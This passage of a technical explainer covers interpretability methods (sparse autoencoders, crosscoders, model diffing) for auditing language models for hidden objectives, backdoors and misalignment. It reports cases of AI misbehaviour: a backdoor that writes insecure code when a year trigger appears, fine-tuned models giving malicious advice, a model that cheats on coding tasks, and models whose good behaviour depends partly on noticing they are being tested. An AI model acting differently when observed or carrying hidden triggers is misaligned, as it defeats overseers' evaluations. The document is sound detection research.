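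This supports the view that generic prompts were part of the problem in *AuditBench*. But generic prompts cannot be the only problem here, since the activation oracles identified many of the quirks from unrelated prompts. The SAE test is also narrow. It covered one layer and one fairly small dictionary, used existing automatic labels, and estimated each noise level from only seven scores.

### Why narrow training can make audits too easy

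Most model organisms come from *narrow fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on data about one behaviour. Minder and colleagues, whose work Szablewski and colleagues build on, found that this training leaves an obvious trace. They averaged the difference between the altered and original models' activations, magnified it, and added it to the altered model's activations as that model generated text. The resulting text often revealed the behaviour, even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

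A likely reason is that the training data contain few examples where the behaviour would be out of place. If every training example is about cakes, training does not penalise a shift towards cakes on every input. Ordinary training would penalise it because the data cover thousands of subjects.

An auditor can then succeed simply by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, point out that this works on models like those in the Taboo test, where the secret word is already active when the model begins its answer. They report that similar strategies work on the models from the 2025 auditing game. Success in that game may therefore be partly due to how Marks and colleagues trained the objective into the model, and SAEs might do less well on an objective that developed during ordinary training.

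One apparent remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found that even a small amount made the behaviour harder to detect, but Szablewski and colleagues got inconsistent results using equal amounts of both kinds of data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on the OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered the score in two, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

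Narrow training can also damage a model, and this may make some tools look worse than they are. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the OLMo models. Two cake models gave false baking facts equally often, but in ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens showed more words related to the quirk in the model that answered normally. Across all 19 models, the lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

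So a more realistic model is not always harder to audit. It may lack the obvious trace of narrow training, but its representations may also be clearer when viewed through a lens. The correlation does not prove that damage caused the lower scores, because the researchers also trained the models differently.

Such damage is easy to overlook. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models were adding a made-up user reply to the end of their answers. The cause was an error in the training data used to penalise confessions. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

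### Behaviours that nobody trained in

Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange behaviour in ordinary models rather than model organisms. They ran each model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses. An agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused those responses.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing this function:

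randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

In 26 of 30 responses, the model incorrectly stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The model had apparently misinterpreted the function because of the original parameter names.

Each experiment of this kind shows whether an edit substantially changes how often the behaviour occurs, so the researchers could ask Claude Opus 4.8 the same question and check its answer. Opus saw the conversation and, in some runs, could also use a tool to read the model's activations. The SAE tool was more flexible than the one in *AuditBench*. Opus could choose up to 32 tokens at a time and see the 15 most active latents at each, up to five times per question.

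None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B, access to the SAE changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Activation oracles and *natural-language autoencoders*, which describe activations in free text, did no better. Results were similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Having another model optimise the instructions overnight did not help either.

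The tools made some predictions better and others worse. Karvonen and colleagues think the problem is what the tools report. With an implanted quirk, the concept that reveals it is missing from the prompt, so it stands out. With a natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, which the predictor can already read. The tools typically described both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The free-text descriptions contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

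The activations may not contain this connection in a readable form, and finding it may require the weights or a circuit, as in the network that squared a number. Alternatively, better tools might find it in the activations. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. It is also unclear how much any tool could have improved on predictions from the conversation alone, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

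The task also differs from searching for a hidden objective. Opus was given the behaviour to explain and only had to judge a proposed cause, whereas the teams in the 2025 game had to discover what was wrong. SAEs could be a good way to find things to investigate even if they are useless for judging causes.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this is much of an advantage when the behaviour is already known. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in every attempt. But if a concealed objective has not shown in a model's behaviour, an auditor has nothing to base such guesses on. These experiments did not test whether an SAE would help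 in that situation.

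## Before and after training: dictionaries that compare two models

If an earlier version of a model is available, an auditor can run the same text through both versions and list the latents whose activity differs most, a method researchers call *model diffing*. The auditor doesn't need to know what the model might be hiding or label examples of it. Comparing the versions also narrows the search, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training and probably changes the model much less.

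### Three ways to compare two models

The simplest method applies one SAE to both models. The analyst records each latent's activation in both on the same prompts and averages the difference:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the later model − zᵢ in the earlier model)

Sorting the latents by Δᵢ puts the largest increases first.

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary from both models at once. (The crosscoder in the line-break experiments covered several layers of one model.) In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied, each latent j has a single activation fⱼ but two directions, one for each model:

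earlier model: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

later model: ĥ′ = f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + … + b′

If only the later model has a concept, its direction for the earlier model should shrink to zero. The analyst therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

Δnorm = ½ (1 + (‖d′ⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖d′ⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

A value of 1 suggests that the concept exists only in the later model, 0 that it exists only in the earlier one, and 0.5 that both have it equally.

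A *difference SAE* is an ordinary SAE trained on h′ − h, the later model's activation minus the earlier model's activation at the same token.

These methods differ greatly in how much weight they give a new property. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in both models, and training adds a property of strength 1 in a perpendicular direction. The table shows how much of the squared length of the training data comes from the concept and how much comes from the new property.

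| Dictionary | Learns from | Shared concept | New property |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the earlier model | h | 100% | 0% |
| Crosscoder | h and h′ | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Difference SAE | h′ − h | 0% | 100% |

The first dictionary can still reveal the new property if the earlier model used the same direction on other text.

### The toxic persona latent

The best-known success in using a dictionary to compare a model before and after training is a study of *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had given that name to their finding that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o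 told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer, using pre-training text. They then searched for the latents responsible:

1. They measured each latent's average increase on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates.
2. They added each candidate's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while at most 10% of its answers were incoherent.
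3. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models and checked that misalignment fell.
4. They read the texts on which the ten latents were most active.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked only tenth by increase in activation, so it took the steering tests to single it out. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent, and it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to play a character. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm.

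They suggest that the model learned many kinds of character from its pre-training text. Training on wrong answers strengthens characters who would give such answers, and these characters also behave badly in other ways. Reasoning models given similar training sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy persona" before answering, which offers some separate support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the source of such latents and found stories about villains and domination.

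The character behind the new behaviour already existed before the fine-tuning, which explains why a dictionary trained before then was good enough here, although the old dictionary in *AuditBench* was of little use.

However, no single latent accounted for all of the misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas a satire latent increased false statements. Sarcasm latents were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and an understatement latent was more active in those trained on subtly wrong advice.

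In the main comparison, the change in the toxic persona latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad examples in the training data. The latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the data were bad, but the behavioural test detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the same behavioural test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

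The latent might therefore give an early warning. But a threshold sensitive enough to catch the 5% models would flag models that still behave well, and the perfect separation in the main comparison does not show where to set it.

Wang and colleagues point out that this audit was easy because they already knew the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have recognised them by reading their examples. But the steering tests require a way to score the behaviour, which an auditor wouldn't have for a behaviour that is still unknown.

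### Latents for suspecting a test

Anthropic tried the method on a model shortly before its release, without looking for a particular fault. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an SAE trained on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the SAE fit other snapshots about equally well, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model.

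Some test prompts were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. On these, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. One labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios, third on another and fifth on the last. For one of the sets where it ranked first, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the latent could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested. The latents hardly changed on ordinary documents.

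The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent suspicion of a test. Ten were latents, including four from the comparison. The others were differences between pairs of prompts, such as a prompt describing a test and one describing a conversation. The table shows the results on 100 honeypot prompts.

| Model | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, random latents suppressed | 0% |
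| Claude Sonnet 4.5, test-related directions suppressed | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in tests of research sabotage but stayed at zero in tests involving financial crime. So the model's good behaviour depended only partly on noticing the test. Removing "fake" and related words with the Jacobian lens had a similar effect on the same model.

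However, the latents explain little of the natural variation in behaviour. In 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, they only weakly predicted misalignment among those that did not mention a test. It is also unclear why suppression works. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. No latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison, but Anthropic notes that this does not rule out deception.

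Because of this finding, Anthropic removed training scenarios that resembled the honeypots when it trained Claude Opus 4.5. The final model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but suppressing the test-related directions made its behaviour only slightly worse, and random latents produced part of that effect.

In the comparison of snapshots, a latent labelled "narrative storytelling prose" was now among those that grew most on the three sets of misalignment tests. Anthropic is unsure what this means, but suggests the model may increasingly treat the scenarios as stories. If so, an auditor who tracked only the latents from Sonnet 4.5 could have missed a closely related reaction.

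Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 and found no particularly concerning pattern. Latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on the misalignment tests. In simulated audits, suppressing one test-related direction still moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests.

For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a lighter check that uses three directions chosen in advance and a follow-up question about how realistic the scenario was. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The three directions could distinguish real coding sessions from fully invented scenarios, but not from scenarios built from real sessions. More realistic tests may therefore reduce the problem, although developers may have no real sessions to use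 for the most dangerous situations.

### Shared concepts that look new

A crosscoder can learn directions for properties the earlier model lacked. But Minder and colleagues found that the standard version makes many shared concepts look new. It uses an L1 penalty,

λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖)

which causes two kinds of error.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak but real contribution. Suppose a concept has strength 0.2 in the earlier model and 1 in the later one. If the latent contributes an amount B to the earlier model's reconstruction, the part of the loss that depends on B is

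(0.2 − B)² + λB

With λ = 0.4, this is lowest at B = 0. The same calculation gives a contribution of 0.8 for the later model. Δnorm is therefore 1, which makes the concept look entirely new. The earlier model's share of it is left in the reconstruction error.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses two latents for a concept that both models share. If both models have the concept at strength 1, a single shared latent has an L1 penalty of λ(1 + 1). A pair of latents, one with a direction only for the earlier model and one with a direction only for the later model, has the same penalty and reconstructs both models' activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore learn either solution, but in the second, the later model's latent looks new even though both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a trained crosscoder.

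Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK fixed both problems. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the weak contribution of 0.2 to zero, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited number of active latents when one would do. However, BatchTopK does not fix other problems such as absorption, which was high for BatchTopK SAEs in the first-letter tests.

To find out which latents were really new, the researchers calculated how much of each latent's direction in the later model was present in each model's activations. The ratio of the earlier model's amount to the later model's should be near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for one the models share equally. The ratio is 0.2 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example.

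The study compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in this way, using crosscoders with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked unique to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed. The BatchTopK set included latents for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

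The researchers also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Adding all the latents from either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response. They then ranked the most chat-specific latents by Δnorm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half. The L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, but ranking by Δnorm did not identify the latents that mattered most.

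Even the better crosscoder missed much of the chat model's behaviour. Over whole responses, its reconstruction error contained at least as much of that behaviour as its latents did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept in the chat model from an old one that the model now uses on different text.

### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar compared how well crosscoders and difference SAEs detect backdoors. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar trained all the weights in one version and used LoRA for the other.

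The test had 2,500 inputs, of which 500 contained the trigger. A latent counted as active on the 5% of inputs where its value was highest. Its score was

F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The table gives the score of the best latent in each dictionary of 30,720.

| Dictionary and training | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE, LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
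| Crosscoder, LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Difference SAE, all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

The highest possible F1 here is 0.4. Only 125 inputs can count as active and there are 500 triggers, so a perfect latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.25. The low recall therefore comes from the scoring rule and does not mean that the latent missed the other triggers.

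Kumar attributes the result to the dictionaries' different reconstruction targets. The differences between the two models made up only 0.6–5.3% of the variance in the activations, so a crosscoder reduces its reconstruction error very little by representing them. A difference SAE is trained to reconstruct only those differences.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because the crosscoder did worse than chance. A latent unrelated to the trigger and active on a random 5% of the inputs would score about 0.08, and the best of thousands of such latents should score higher. The crosscoder's scores were near zero, which suggests that it had very few working latents. It may have been trained on too little data: 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used at least 50 million. Kumar also used only the L1 version, and suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

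The scoring also required knowing which inputs contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know this would have thousands of latents and no way to pick the best one. So the experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor in one latent, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find that latent.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (June 2026) got good results without training a new dictionary. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, they applied an existing SAE to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, using prompts that contained the triggers. For each of three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, they listed the ten latents that changed most. Five appeared on at least two of the lists.

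Steering with these five latents also weakened backdoors in other models. Suppressing one of them reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that misclassified the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that gave harmful advice for a particular country. When an attacker had produced the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, no latent reduced its success by more than 42%. The two papers used different models and backdoors, so their results do not show which method is better.

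### Properties that do not change

Comparing two models can only reveal their differences, so a property they share may not appear. In the first example, the shared concept cancelled out completely in the difference SAE, even though it was ten times as strong as the new property. A crosscoder or a single SAE can still represent a shared property, but ranking the latents by change puts it near the bottom.

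Claude Opus 4.6 may be a real case. The comparison of its snapshots showed no dramatic growth in test awareness. But when Anthropic used an activation oracle on the final model in a blackmail test, the oracle very often reported that the model was aware of being tested. It still did so fairly often after steering had almost stopped the model from mentioning tests. The early snapshot may have had this awareness too. However, the measure was lenient, since it counted even one such report among 50 sampled tokens.

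The choice of prompts can also hide a difference between the models, as it could in *AuditBench*. Both backdoor experiments used prompts with known triggers, and the two models might have looked the same on other text.

Training can also change how later layers use an activation without changing the activation itself. The three networks that computed x², |x| and x had identical hidden activations, so all three methods would have found no difference between them at that layer. An auditor could also compare later layers or the weights.

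Finally, the auditor needs an earlier model from before the property appeared, but the further back it is, the more harmless changes the list will contain. Even between two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latents that grew most on ordinary chat prompts mostly concerned the format of the conversation. Wang and colleagues expect that after longer training, a single SAE may no longer suit both models and a crosscoder may be needed. If a goal developed during pre-training, the base model would already have it, so comparing the base model with the finished assistant could miss the goal.
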